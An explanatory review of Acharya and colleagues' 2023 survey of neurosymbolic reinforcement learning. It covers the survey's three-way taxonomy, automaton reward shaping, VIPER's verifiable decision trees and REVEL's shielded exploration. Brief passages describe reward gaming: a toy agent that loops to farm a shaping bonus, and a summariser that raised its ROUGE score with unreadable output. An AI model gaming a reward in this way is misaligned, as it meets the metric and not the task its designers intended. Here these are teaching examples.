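# "Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning": the 2023 survey by Acharya, Raza, Dourado, Velasquez and Song

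## What the survey is and the ideas it builds on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In neurosymbolic RL, the agent's behaviour comes partly from a neural network, which learns patterns from data, and partly from a symbolic component, which works with explicit rules, logic, programs, automata or graphs. In September 2023, Acharya, Raza and three colleagues posted a survey of the field online, titled *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They sorted 22 works into three categories, according to whether the network serves the symbolic component, the symbolic component guides the network, or each feeds the other. They also argued that combining the two makes agents safer and easier to understand, and they named four open problems.

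*IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript in March 2023 and printed the survey in May 2024. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper from November, cites it. Kamal Acharya, the first author, was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where Houbing Song, the last author, was an associate professor. Waleed Raza and Carlos Dourado list Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University as their affiliation, and Alvaro Velasquez lists the University of Colorado. Velasquez and Song were associate editors of the journal. Two grants from the US National Science Foundation supported the survey. The same grants supported *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024), a companion survey on testing and verifying neurosymbolic systems by Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, including Velasquez and Song.

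According to his biography in the paper, Velasquez had a second job at the time, running the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists his time at the agency as August 2022 to August 2025. He now heads a company named Neurosymbolic Intelligence.

DARPA (2022) had opened ANSR to proposals in June 2022, under an earlier manager, Sandeep Neema. The aim was to develop hybrid algorithms that the military could trust to act on their own. Velasquez informally defined trust as "confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform an underspecified task" in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), which announced the research teams in the same month that the survey appeared. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, from SRI, a research institute that took part, gives the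 programme's more technical definition. Under that definition, a trustworthy system withstands both natural and hostile disturbances, behaves predictably with respect to a specification, and comes with a body of evidence from which engineers can assess its risks. The programme's hypothesis was that machine learning fails in part because it cannot take in background knowledge and treats each data set as unrelated to the others. The teams were to start in game environments and finish, after three phases, with a live exercise in which an autonomous system carried out a reconnaissance mission. Velasquez, one of the survey's authors, was therefore managing a large public programme built on the approach that the survey recommends. This is a reason to look closely at how the survey's evidence was chosen, though it does not make the survey wrong.

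### Reinforcement learning

A robot starts on the middle square of a five-square corridor. The first square has a key, which the robot picks up when it gets there, and the fifth has a locked door. The *state* is what the robot needs to know to choose an action, which here is the square it is on and whether it holds the key. Its *actions* are a step left and a step right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a *reward* of 1 when it reaches the door with the key, and 0 at every other step. The *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state. The best policy here is to go left when it doesn't have the key and right when it does.

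The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. The robot reaches the door on its sixth step under the best policy, after five steps of delay, so the starting state has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The value is 1 when the robot has the key and is one step from the door.

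Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This is a demand on whoever describes the problem. Leave the key out of the description, and the middle square alone no longer settles which way the robot should go. The best values V satisfy an equation that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman:

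V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount, which is 0.9 in the corridor. A state's value is the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any single action can bring.

An agent that has the probabilities can calculate the values by working backwards from the door, without taking a step. This is called planning, the other topic in the survey's title. RL is for the more common case in which the agent does not have the probabilities and must learn from experience, often in a simulator.

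The corridor has at most ten states, so their values fit in a table, but a robot's camera can produce far too many images for that. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network that represents the policy or estimates the value of actions, and the network can produce an answer for states the agent has never seen. Acharya and colleagues write that deep RL solved the "curse of dimensionality", the explosion in the number of states as their description grows. It would be more accurate to say that deep RL eased the problem, because much of the difficulty returns as a need for data.

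### What each tradition does well and badly

Symbolic AI, the rule-based approach that prevailed from the 1950s to the 1980s, could handle the corridor with two lines of code, one sending the robot to the key if it doesn't have it and the other sending it to the door if it does. The program would work unchanged in a corridor of a thousand squares. Anyone can read it, and the proof that the robot always reaches the door is short. But a person has to write the program, and it works only if another part of the robot can reliably detect whether the key is in the gripper.

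A neural network has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can learn from thousands of images what a held key looks like, which nobody knows how to write down as rules, and it handles bad light and odd angles about as well as its training data allow. But what it learns is stored as numerical weights, which a person cannot read as an argument. Acharya and colleagues use the usual term, black box, and contrast this with symbolic systems, which have explicit chains of inference but handle large amounts of incomplete data badly. DARPA made the same point when it launched ANSR, saying that engineers can give assurances about systems that reason with symbols, but that such systems are not robust to the uncertainties of the real world.

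The survey also likens deep learning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, automatic thinking, and symbolic AI to slow, effortful thinking. The analogy is helpful, but it gives no reason to expect that combining the two will work in a machine.

Researchers are still arguing for combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) object to the field's reliance on ever more data, computing power and model parameters, though they grant that it has brought success. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call hybrids the most promising path to systems that join pattern recognition with robust reasoning. Both papers argue for a direction of research, and whether a given hybrid does better than a plain network has to be tested on each task.

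### The case against deep RL alone

Acharya and colleagues first criticize deep RL for the amount of data it needs. Rainbow, an agent for Atari video games that DeepMind published in 2017, was then the best of its kind in both score and data efficiency. According to the survey, it still needed about 83 hours of play, on top of the computing time for training, to reach a level that many people reach in minutes. Acharya and colleagues cite no measurement of how long people take. The 83-hour figure was also six years old when they used it, and they give no newer one, so it is better evidence about deep RL in 2017 than about deep RL in general.

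They add that algorithms built for one domain usually beat deep RL. Their example is the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which they say relied mainly on classical control techniques such as convex optimisation. Their only support is a link to the company's research page.

A *sparse* reward arrives only when the agent reaches the goal, as in the corridor, so until then the agent has nothing to learn from. This hardly matters with five squares, because a robot that steps left or right at random needs only 34 steps on average to fetch the key and open the door, compared with 6 for the best policy. In a corridor of 101 squares, with the robot again starting in the middle, the best policy takes 150 steps and the random robot takes 17,650 on average. In a task with more than one dimension, or with several things to do in the right order, an agent may never find the reward.

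The standard remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that the agent learns before it first completes the task. But the agent then maximises the reward as written, which may not lead it to complete the task. In the five-square corridor, for example, the designer might try to draw the robot towards the key by adding 0.2 each time it steps onto the second square without the key. Fetching the key and opening the door is then worth about 0.79, while stepping on and off the second square for ever is worth about 1.05, so the best policy never opens the door.

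The survey gives a real example, a system trained by RL to summarise text. Its reward was ROUGE, a score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The system raised its score, but its summaries were hard to read, and a version with lower scores produced better ones. The example is good, but it doesn't quite illustrate shaping, because ROUGE was a poor substitute for the goal itself, a readable summary, rather than an extra reward on the way to it. A symbolic component can supply better intermediate rewards when somebody can state the task exactly, as with the key and the door. It is much less clear what rule would define a readable summary.

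In a plain-language article on the survey, Acharya (2024) adds two further complaints about deep RL: what it produces is hard for people to interpret and hard for engineers to verify where safety is at stake. The survey moves quickly from these problems to its remedy, describing the neurosymbolic combination as something that "appears to be a solution to many of the issues". The examples show deep RL in difficulty but don't test whether a symbolic part helps, so the evidence for that has to come from the 22 works.

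### How the authors chose and described the 22 works

Acharya and colleagues call their survey "the first of its kind". They had found surveys of neurosymbolic AI and many of RL, but none of the two together. The claim is plausible if read narrowly, but *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making*, by Núñez Molina, Mesejo Santiago and Fernández Olivares, covers closely related topics. They review planning, RL and hybrids of the two, and also conclude that neurosymbolic methods are promising.

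The survey briefly describes each work and classifies it in two tables. One table lists the type of neural network and the form of symbolic knowledge, and the other lists the RL algorithm, states, actions and form of the policy. The entry for DeepPath, a system that answers questions by walking through a graph of facts, is especially informative. Its states are entities in the graph, its actions are the relations that lead from one entity to the next, and a network trained by policy gradients (small adjustments that make well-rewarded actions more likely) chooses among them. Many other entries give little information. The tables list the neural part of half the works only as "DNN", a deep neural network, and the state space of eight works as a "multi-dimensional vector", a term that fits almost any data a computer can process.

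It is unclear how the survey's 22 works were chosen. Its stated scope is "notable works" in one place and "all the relevant work done in the past" in another. It gives no databases, search terms or inclusion criteria, and does not report how many papers were considered and rejected. This matters for the group on reward shaping, which contains three papers, all coauthored by Velasquez, who also coauthored the survey. He has worked on the subject for years, and the papers may well belong there, but a reader cannot tell whether they represent research on reward shaping or only the part of it that he knew best.

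The survey gives even fewer results. Its descriptions are full of verbs like "outperforms", but they rarely include amounts. The only performance figure for any of the 22 is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over an older version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero is DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. For the rest, readers have to go to the original papers to find out how large an improvement was, or against what baseline.

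Velasquez and Song later coauthored a survey with a much stricter method, *Neuro-symbolic agentic AI* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2026), in the journal *Computer Science Review*. It followed PRISMA, a reporting standard from medical research that requires reviewers to account for every paper they found and dropped. The team searched six databases for work from January 2020 to November 2025 and found 1,428 records. Removing duplicates left 787, screening titles and abstracts left 392, and reading the full texts left 178. For each paper, the team also recorded its limitations, its known failures and whether others could reproduce it. This allowed them to count what was missing, and they report explainability (28%) and systems' monitoring of their own reasoning (5%) as critical gaps in the research.

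The later survey by Hakim and colleagues does not replace the earlier one, because it has a wider subject that includes agents built on large language models as well as those trained by RL. Following a protocol also does not settle which systems count as neurosymbolic. Hakim and colleagues set out to exclude purely neural systems, yet they mark two of the six major neurosymbolic frameworks in their table, Reflexion and MetaGPT, as lacking symbolic reasoning.

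## The three categories and how well they sort the work

The survey's three categories come from *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021), in which Yu, Yang and colleagues sorted systems that combine neural networks and symbols by how the two parts connect. In *learning for reasoning*, the network either turns raw data into symbols or narrows down the possibilities that the symbolic component has to search, and the symbolic component then finds the answer. In *reasoning for learning*, the network finds the answer and symbolic knowledge guides its training, for instance through a penalty whenever the network's output breaks a rule. In *learning-reasoning*, the output of each part becomes an input to the other.

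Yu and colleagues were writing mostly about systems that classify images or answer questions. Of the twenty or so in their main table, only PROLONETS, which uses rules written by a person as the starting point for an agent's training, involves RL. Acharya and colleagues carried the scheme over to RL by asking which part chooses the action:

| | Learning for reasoning | Reasoning for learning | Learning-reasoning |
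|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the action | Symbolic component | Neural network | Symbolic component, which also guides the network |
| Flow of information | From network to symbolic component | From symbolic component to network | Both ways |
| Connection | Serial | Parallel | Two-way |
| Number of works | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Subgroups | Turning raw data into symbols (7), reasoning over knowledge graphs (2), verification (2), games (1) | Programmatic policies (4), reward shaping (3), task segmentation (1), starting from expert knowledge (1) | Task segmentation (1) |

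The first three rows sort systems by how they are built, while most of the subgroups sort them by purpose, so the two need not match.

### Learning for reasoning: deep symbolic RL

The oldest of the 22 works, *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016), presents a small system that plays a simple video game. The player moves a plus sign around a board, gaining a point for touching a cross and losing one for touching a circle.

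The network finds the objects. Garnelo and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it, on 5,000 random images of the game. At each pixel they took the learned feature that responded most strongly, and they kept the pixels where this response passed a threshold, ideally one pixel per object. Without any labels for shapes such as crosses, the system gave objects with similar patterns of response the same type and created a new type for any object unlike the earlier ones.

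The next stage follows each object from frame to frame, using how far it has moved, whether its type has changed and how many neighbours it has. The system then discards absolute positions and keeps only facts about objects that are close together, such as "there is a cross two squares above the plus sign".

The last stage is Q-learning, a standard RL method from the 1980s. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s, and the agent corrects the estimate after each step:

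Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount and α sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and one that takes the latest step into account. The system keeps a small table for each pair of object types, such as the plus sign and a cross, rather than one enormous table for the whole board, so what it learns about one cross applies to every cross. To choose a move, it adds up the entries for all nearby objects and takes the move with the highest total.

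Garnelo and colleagues compared their system with DQN, DeepMind's deep RL agent for Atari games, by measuring the share of crosses among the objects each agent touched. When the objects always started in the same grid, DQN reached 100% and the symbolic system only about 70%, because DQN had found a diagonal path with only crosses on it. When the objects started in random places, the symbolic system again reached about 70%, while DQN was still at chance, about 50%, after 1,000 rounds of 100 steps. The result was much the same when both agents trained on the grid and were then tested on random layouts.

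This is some evidence that an object-based description carries over to new layouts, but it comes from one toy game with three shapes. Garnelo and colleagues also allowed that DQN might eventually learn the random boards with more training on them, but they doubted that it would ever do so by training on the grid alone.

Acharya and colleagues describe the system more favorably, writing that it outperformed traditional RL in a range of environments. Those environments were four variants of one game, and DQN won on one of the two where the agents trained and competed on the same kind of board. The survey also lists the system's symbolic knowledge as first-order logic. Garnelo and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version of that logic for the full architecture, but the prototype they tested used the small tables to make its choices. The system still fits the category well, because the network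 supplies the symbols and the tables determine the move.

### Reasoning for learning: rewards from an automaton

The three reward-shaping papers that Velasquez co-wrote all use an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions that tracks progress through a task. For a robot that must fetch a key and open a door, the automaton has three states: "no key", "has key" and "door open". Automata are useful when a reward depends on what happened earlier. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues describe an assistive robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes medication soon after eating. A snapshot of the room may not show whether the patient has eaten, but an automaton can record this.

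An automaton also makes it easy to add intermediate rewards. The designer gives each of its states a number, called a *potential*. Whenever the automaton changes state, the agent receives the new potential minus the old one, on top of the ordinary reward. For example, opening the door might earn a reward of 1, with potentials of 0.5 for "has key" and 0 for the start and end states. If later rewards count in full, picking up the key earns 0 + (0.5 − 0) = 0.5, and opening the door earns 1 + (0 − 0.5) = 0.5. The total is still 1, as it would be without the potentials, but the robot gets half of it as soon as it picks up the key.

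The potentials cancel out over any complete run, so the robot cannot gain extra reward by going in circles. If it could drop the key, it would lose 0.5 by dropping it and gain 0.5 by picking it up again. The corridor robot in the previous section, by contrast, could collect its bonus of 0.2 forever. With discounting, the designer multiplies the new potential by γ before subtracting the old one, and shaping does not change which policy is best. In tests with PROST, an existing planning program, the automaton-based shaping in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* led to better solutions while keeping this guarantee.

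In such a scheme, the bonus depends on where the agent is in the automaton, but the potentials stay fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes this from methods that revise the shaping rule itself. Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues (2021) developed one such method in *Dynamic Automaton-Guided Reward Shaping for Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

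In Monte Carlo tree search, an agent plans by simulating sequences of moves from its current state. It builds a tree of possible futures, exploring promising branches more often, and then favours the move it tried most. A neural network estimates how good each newly reached state is, so the agent doesn't have to play every sequence to the end.

The shaping affects which branches the agent explores. In *Verification-Guided Tree Search* (2020), a forerunner of the method, Velasquez and Melcer scored each possible move as the sum of three terms:

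score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + U(s, a) + Y(s, a, ω)

Q is how well the move has done so far, U is a bonus for moves the agent has seldom tried, and ω is the current state of the automaton. For each transition in the automaton, the agent keeps a success rate, which is the number of times the transition was part of a successful run divided by the number of times it occurred. The new term, Y, is the highest success rate among the transitions that lie ahead in the explored tree after move a. If the robot has picked up the key in 20 runs and gone on to open the door in 5 of them, the transition to "has key" has a success rate of 0.25. A branch that reaches only the key receives a bonus of 0.25, and one that also reaches the door receives 1.

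So nobody has to choose the values, and they change as the agent learns. Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues (2022) explain the advantage in *Multi-Agent Tree Search with Dynamic Reward Shaping*, which extends the method to several agents. Suppose an agent can complete a task by doing either *a* twice or *b* twice, but can rarely do *b* a second time. Fixed values based on the distance to the goal in the automaton make the two routes equally attractive, whereas values based on success rates soon favour *a*.

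The bonus also exists only inside the search. The agent's actual reward is still 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so it cannot earn reward by collecting bonuses. But the bonus influences the agent's moves, and success rates don't cancel out as potentials do, so the guarantee about the best policy does not automatically carry over. Acharya and colleagues mistakenly write that the automaton's states correspond to the agent's learning phases rather than to stages of the task.

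The 2021 paper reports that the shaping helps with sparse rewards, and that what an agent learns about an automaton in one environment can help it in another environment with the same objective. Velasquez and Melcer had tested the earlier version on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent had to collect wood, turn it into three tools at a factory and carry them home. The agent could hold only two pieces of wood at a time and received no reward until it finished. Over 100 random layouts, the search did better with the automaton than without it.

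The 2022 extension gives more detailed figures for two games. In one, two infiltrators try to get a key and open a treasure chest, while two guards try to spot them both and check on the treasure. After two million moves per team, shaping had increased the infiltrators' total reward by 69% and the guards' by 62%. In the other game, two gladiators hunt a "goliath" that is also hunting them. The gladiators gained 64% from shaping and the goliath only 13%. When moves sometimes went astray at random, the gains across the two games ranged from 24% to 154%. Each comparison was with the same tree search without shaping. The automaton clearly helped, but the experiments do not test whether learned values are better than fixed ones.

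*RLAF* (2025), which Velasquez also co-wrote, instead uses the automaton to rank stretches of the agent's behaviour by their progress through the task. The agent then learns a reward function from the rankings. The resulting policy is provably close to optimal if the rankings are consistent, the reward function is flexible enough and the agent explores sufficiently. In experiments, the method often beat other automaton-based methods, a comparison the 2022 paper lacks.

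The remaining work in the group, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), covers tasks that never end, such as returning to a charging point again and again. Logicians call such requirements *omega-regular*. According to Acharya and colleagues, the method translates the requirement into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run keeps returning to certain states. It then derives a reward whose long-run average an ordinary RL algorithm can maximise, and the paper includes a proof that the learned policy converges to the best one. "Reward shaping" is a loose description of this method, because it creates a reward from a specification rather than adding to an existing one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, classing one method with a self-contained reward as reward replacement.

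### Learning-reasoning: SDRL

The only work in the third category is SDRL (symbolic deep reinforcement learning), which Lyu, Yang and colleagues published in 2019. Acharya and colleagues describe a system with three parts. A planner uses prior symbolic knowledge to make a long-term plan. A controller, a deep RL agent, learns to carry out the steps of the plan using *intrinsic* rewards, which the system generates itself. A meta-controller uses the *extrinsic* reward, which comes from the environment, to assess how well the controller's training is going, and proposes new goals to the planner.

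In the key-and-door task, the planner might start with "fetch the key, then open the door", and the controller would practise the two steps separately. If the controller kept failing to reach the key, the meta-controller would report the failure to the planner, which could try a different plan.

Information clearly flows both ways in SDRL, the only member of the learning-reasoning category. But in the survey's comparison table, the symbolic component of a learning-reasoning system generates the actions, while in SDRL the network makes the individual moves. SDRL therefore fits the definition only if a whole subtask counts as an action. It also closely resembles DeepSynth, the "task segmentation" entry under reasoning for learning. DeepSynth learns an automaton that divides a task into subgoals, then uses it to guide a network. If the automaton comes from the agent's own experience, information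 flows both ways in DeepSynth too.

### The hard cases

VIPER and PIRL both copy a trained network's behaviour into a form that people can read. VIPER produces a decision tree, while PIRL searches for a program that acts as much like the network as possible. In both, information flows from the network to the symbolic component, which then makes the decisions. By the survey's definitions, both belong under learning for reasoning, but Acharya and colleagues put only VIPER there and place PIRL under reasoning for learning.

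Symbolic knowledge arguably guides what a PIRL agent ends up with, because PIRL's designers first decide what kinds of program the search may consider. The same argument applies to VIPER, which limits its result to decision trees. The survey seems to separate the two by purpose, placing VIPER in the verification subgroup and PIRL in the one for programmatic policies. These purposes overlap, however, since Acharya and colleagues mention that PIRL's policies can be verified too.

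PROPEL and REVEL are an even closer pair. PROPEL, from 2019, combines RL with imitation of an expert and, according to the survey, uses a program to encode prior knowledge of the task. REVEL, a 2020 method for safe exploration, builds on PROPEL and shares two of its authors. It uses a verified symbolic policy to protect a network during training, then uses the trained network to improve the symbolic policy. That is a two-way exchange, yet Acharya and colleagues file REVEL under learning for reasoning and PROPEL under reasoning for learning. They could argue that REVEL's verified policy can override the network and so determines the action, while PROPEL's program constrains what the agent learns. But REVEL's symbolic policy also constrains its network, which would put both methods in the same category.

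The survey's table of RL components has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists a neural network as the policy for seven of the twelve works under learning for reasoning, where the symbolic component should choose the action. Some of these entries may just be mislabelled. In Deep Symbolic Policy, a network generates symbolic policies, which then control the agent. In DeepPath, however, the network does choose which relation to follow through the graph of facts. The strongest argument for placing DeepPath in this category is that its overall task is reasoning and the network narrows the search, one of the two roles Yu and colleagues gave to networks in this category.

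AlphaGo Zero also raises the question of what counts as neurosymbolic. Acharya and colleagues mistakenly list its symbolic part as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in a decision. AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, and its tree consists of possible continuations of the game.

With the label corrected, there is a good argument for including AlphaGo Zero under learning for reasoning, because the search picks the move and the network makes the search manageable by suggesting moves and evaluating positions. The survey also summarises a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, and one of his six types, a neural pattern-recognition subroutine inside a symbolic problem solver, describes this arrangement well. However, Acharya and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero uses no domain knowledge, which leaves the symbolic side with little beyond the rules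 of Go and the search procedure. If that is enough, DeepMind's later program for chess and shogi should qualify too, but it appears in the survey's history of RL and not among the 22 works.

One could also argue that AlphaGo Zero belongs in the third category, because the results of its search train the network that guides the search. Velasquez and Melcer's system trains its network in a similar way and also uses search to pick the move. It differs mainly in using an automaton to guide the search. Yet Acharya and colleagues place automaton-guided tree search under reasoning for learning, where the network should choose the action, and AlphaGo Zero under learning for reasoning.

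Much of this confusion probably comes from applying the scheme to RL. Yu and colleagues defined a neurosymbolic system as a function that takes data and symbols and produces an answer, and it is usually clear which part of such a system produces the answer. An RL agent first trains and then acts, and its parts can swap roles between the two stages. A program may guide a network during training and then replace it, or a network may help train a program and then no longer be used. The counts of 12, 9 and 1 are therefore unreliable, especially the 1. There is a strong case for putting both REVEL and AlphaGo Zero in the third category, so two-way systems were less rare than the survey suggests.

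In the plain-language article on the survey, Acharya lists programmatic policies under learning-reasoning and safe exploration under reasoning for learning, which would move PIRL, PROPEL and REVEL to different categories. Acharya also gives a more modest reason for the categories there, that they describe the "direction of help" between the two parts.

The categories still help in working out how a system might fail. When a network supplies the symbols, it can supply the wrong ones, and valid reasoning from them may then lead to a bad decision. When symbolic knowledge guides a network, incomplete or mistaken rules can lead the agent to learn worse behaviour than it would have without them. An engineer can check a system like REVEL for both risks without deciding which category it belongs to.

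## Whether symbolic parts make agents understandable and safe

Acharya and colleagues say that symbolic components make agents easier to understand and safer, but they never set out the argument step by step. Their remarks amount to three premises: people can read a symbolic policy, they can check whatever they can read, and an agent is safer once they have checked it. The main evidence is VIPER and REVEL, the two works the survey lists under verification.

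The argument doesn't apply to every system in the survey. When an automaton only supplies rewards during training, for example, the trained agent is an ordinary neural network, as hard to interpret as any other. Yet Acharya and colleagues write that guidance from a symbolic component can make the network more interpretable.

A similar distinction matters for safety. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) separate encouraging an agent to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. A penalty in the reward only encourages the agent, because one that loses 1 point for crossing a line and gains 2 on the other side will cross it. A component that checks every action before the agent takes it can enforce the rule by blocking the crossing each time. VIPER and REVEL both keep an explicit symbolic part in the finished agent, so they are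 a fair test of the survey's argument.

### VIPER: checking a copy of the network

VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), trains a decision tree to imitate a network that already performs well. In the first round, the network plays, and VIPER records its action in each state and fits a tree to the records. In later rounds, the tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. The tree needs these examples because its mistakes can lead to states the network never reaches.

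Some mistakes cost much more than others, so VIPER gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is again the value of state s and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there, with the network making all the other moves. The weight is the expected reward that the worst possible move would lose. If the network can expect a reward of 10 and the worst move would reduce it to 9.5, the weight is 0.5. If the worst move would end the game with no reward, the weight is 10, and VIPER draws that state twenty times as often for the tree's training data. Bastani and colleagues also construct a task where counting mistakes would be misleading, because a policy that departs from the best one at a single step earns nothing, while a policy that departs from it at every step but one earns almost the maximum.

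On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score of 21. Imitation without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The original network played from screen images, but the tree received numbers for the position and motion of the ball and paddle, which a separate step extracted from the images. Anything that Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree assumes that those numbers are correct.

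They then measured robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the tree chooses a different move. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex, a leading tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex was analysing a network that Bastani and colleagues had trained separately on the numerical inputs, so the test does not compare the tree with the network it imitated, but the difference in speed is still large. Robustness also does not show that a policy plays well, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust and would lose.

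Proving that a policy never loses requires a model of how the game works, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for Atari Pong. They wrote a simpler version of the game, with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in tests. They then used Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. Z3 found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

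Bastani and colleagues found two repairs: adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same reasoning applies to the next 40 steps, so the tree never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

This is good evidence that checking makes an agent safer, because the proof attempt exposed a failure that ordinary testing had missed. But the flaw was in the tree, not in the network it copied. Acharya and colleagues write that the extracted model can be used to analyse the original policy's correctness, but doing so here would have led an engineer to attribute to the network a fault it did not have. The proof about the repaired tree also does not establish whether the network has other faults, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. To benefit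 from the proof, the engineer has to use the tree in place of the network.

The engineer also has to choose the right property to prove. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. Both the network and its tree scored perfectly, because the reward only required that the pole not tip too far. A stable controller would also bring the pole back upright after a small disturbance, but neither of these was stable. To get a tree that they could prove stable, Bastani and colleagues had to replace the network with a teacher from classical control theory.

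### Trees too large to read

A computer can check a decision tree of 769 nodes in seconds, but few people could keep it in mind. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) accept that VIPER's trees are transparent, since anyone can trace a decision from top to bottom, but argue that they have too many rules to be interpretable. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes. The survey describes VIPER's output as "a small, interpretable model", but Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER for verification and distinguished their work from earlier research on interpretability.

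Kohler and colleagues build smaller trees by letting each test compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. One comparison can replace many tests against fixed numbers. Their method then turns the tree into a short Python program that an expert can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games and had comparable scores on the other two. They also matched the network on HalfCheetah, but failed on two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. For the Atari games, the programs received the objects' positions from the game's memory, so these results don't show whether a readable policy can work from raw images.

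Kohler and colleagues also dispute the benefit of VIPER's weights. On the standard version of Pong, trees of the same size scored about equally with and without the weights. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that they used a different type of test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But it is unclear how far the tenfold saving in Bastani and colleagues' experiment applies to other set-ups.

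It is therefore doubtful that a policy has to be readable to be checked, or that being readable is enough. Z3 and similar tools can check decision trees that nobody would want to read, because a tree divides the possible states into regions with a simple rule in each. A short program that plays Atari Pong may be easy to read, but without a model of the game nobody can prove that it wins.

### REVEL: a verified fallback during training

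VIPER's checks come after training, but an agent learning by trial and error can do damage before then. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with REVEL, which combines a network with a *shield*, a simple policy that takes over when the network's proposed action could be unsafe. The shield divides the states into regions and has a linear rule for each.

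REVEL uses an *invariant* to decide when the shield should act. This is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one. An agent that starts from any state in the set and follows the shield must stay in the set, even in the worst case. Before each step, a *monitor* computes every state that the network's action could lead to. If all of them are in the invariant, the agent takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the shield's.

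Suppose a robot moves along a track on which positions 0 to 10 are safe. Its next position is its current position plus its action, give or take 0.5. The shield moves the robot by −1 if it is above 5 and by +1 otherwise. From above 5, the robot lands between 3.5 and 9.5, and from 5 or below, it lands between 0.5 and 6.5. The shield therefore never takes it outside the range 0 to 10, so the whole range can be the invariant.

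If the network proposes +1 at position 8, the robot will land between 8.5 and 9.5, so the monitor allows the move. If the network proposes +1 again at position 9, the robot could reach 10.5, so the shield instead moves it by −1, to between 7.5 and 8.5.

The calculation with ranges is a simple case of *abstract interpretation*, which REVEL uses to prove its shields safe. There are infinitely many positions between 0 and 10, so the verifier tracks ranges guaranteed to contain every position the robot could reach. These ranges may be wider than necessary, so the verifier may reject a safe shield, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

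REVEL improves the network and the shield in a loop of three steps:

1. **Lift.** REVEL trains a network to imitate the current shield and combines the two into one policy.
2. **Update.** The network learns from experience. The shield and the invariant stay the same, so the combined policy remains safe however the network changes.
3. **Project.** REVEL searches for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and that it can still prove safe.

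If the network in the example learned that rewards were highest near position 8, the new shield might turn the robot back above 8 instead of above 5. The robot could get no further than 9.5. A shield that turned it back only above 9 would fail the proof, because the robot could move from 9 to 10.5. REVEL never has to verify the network itself, which would be impractical. Anderson and colleagues report that leading tools could not verify even one of their networks in half an hour.

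They tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks, such as driving around an obstacle or following another car. The baselines were DDPG, a deep RL algorithm, with a penalty for safety violations added to its reward, and CPO, which is designed to keep violations below a set limit. Each baseline violated the safety requirement in eight of the ten tasks, though not the same eight. In the eight tasks where CPO had violations, the average ranged from 1 to 9,906 per run.

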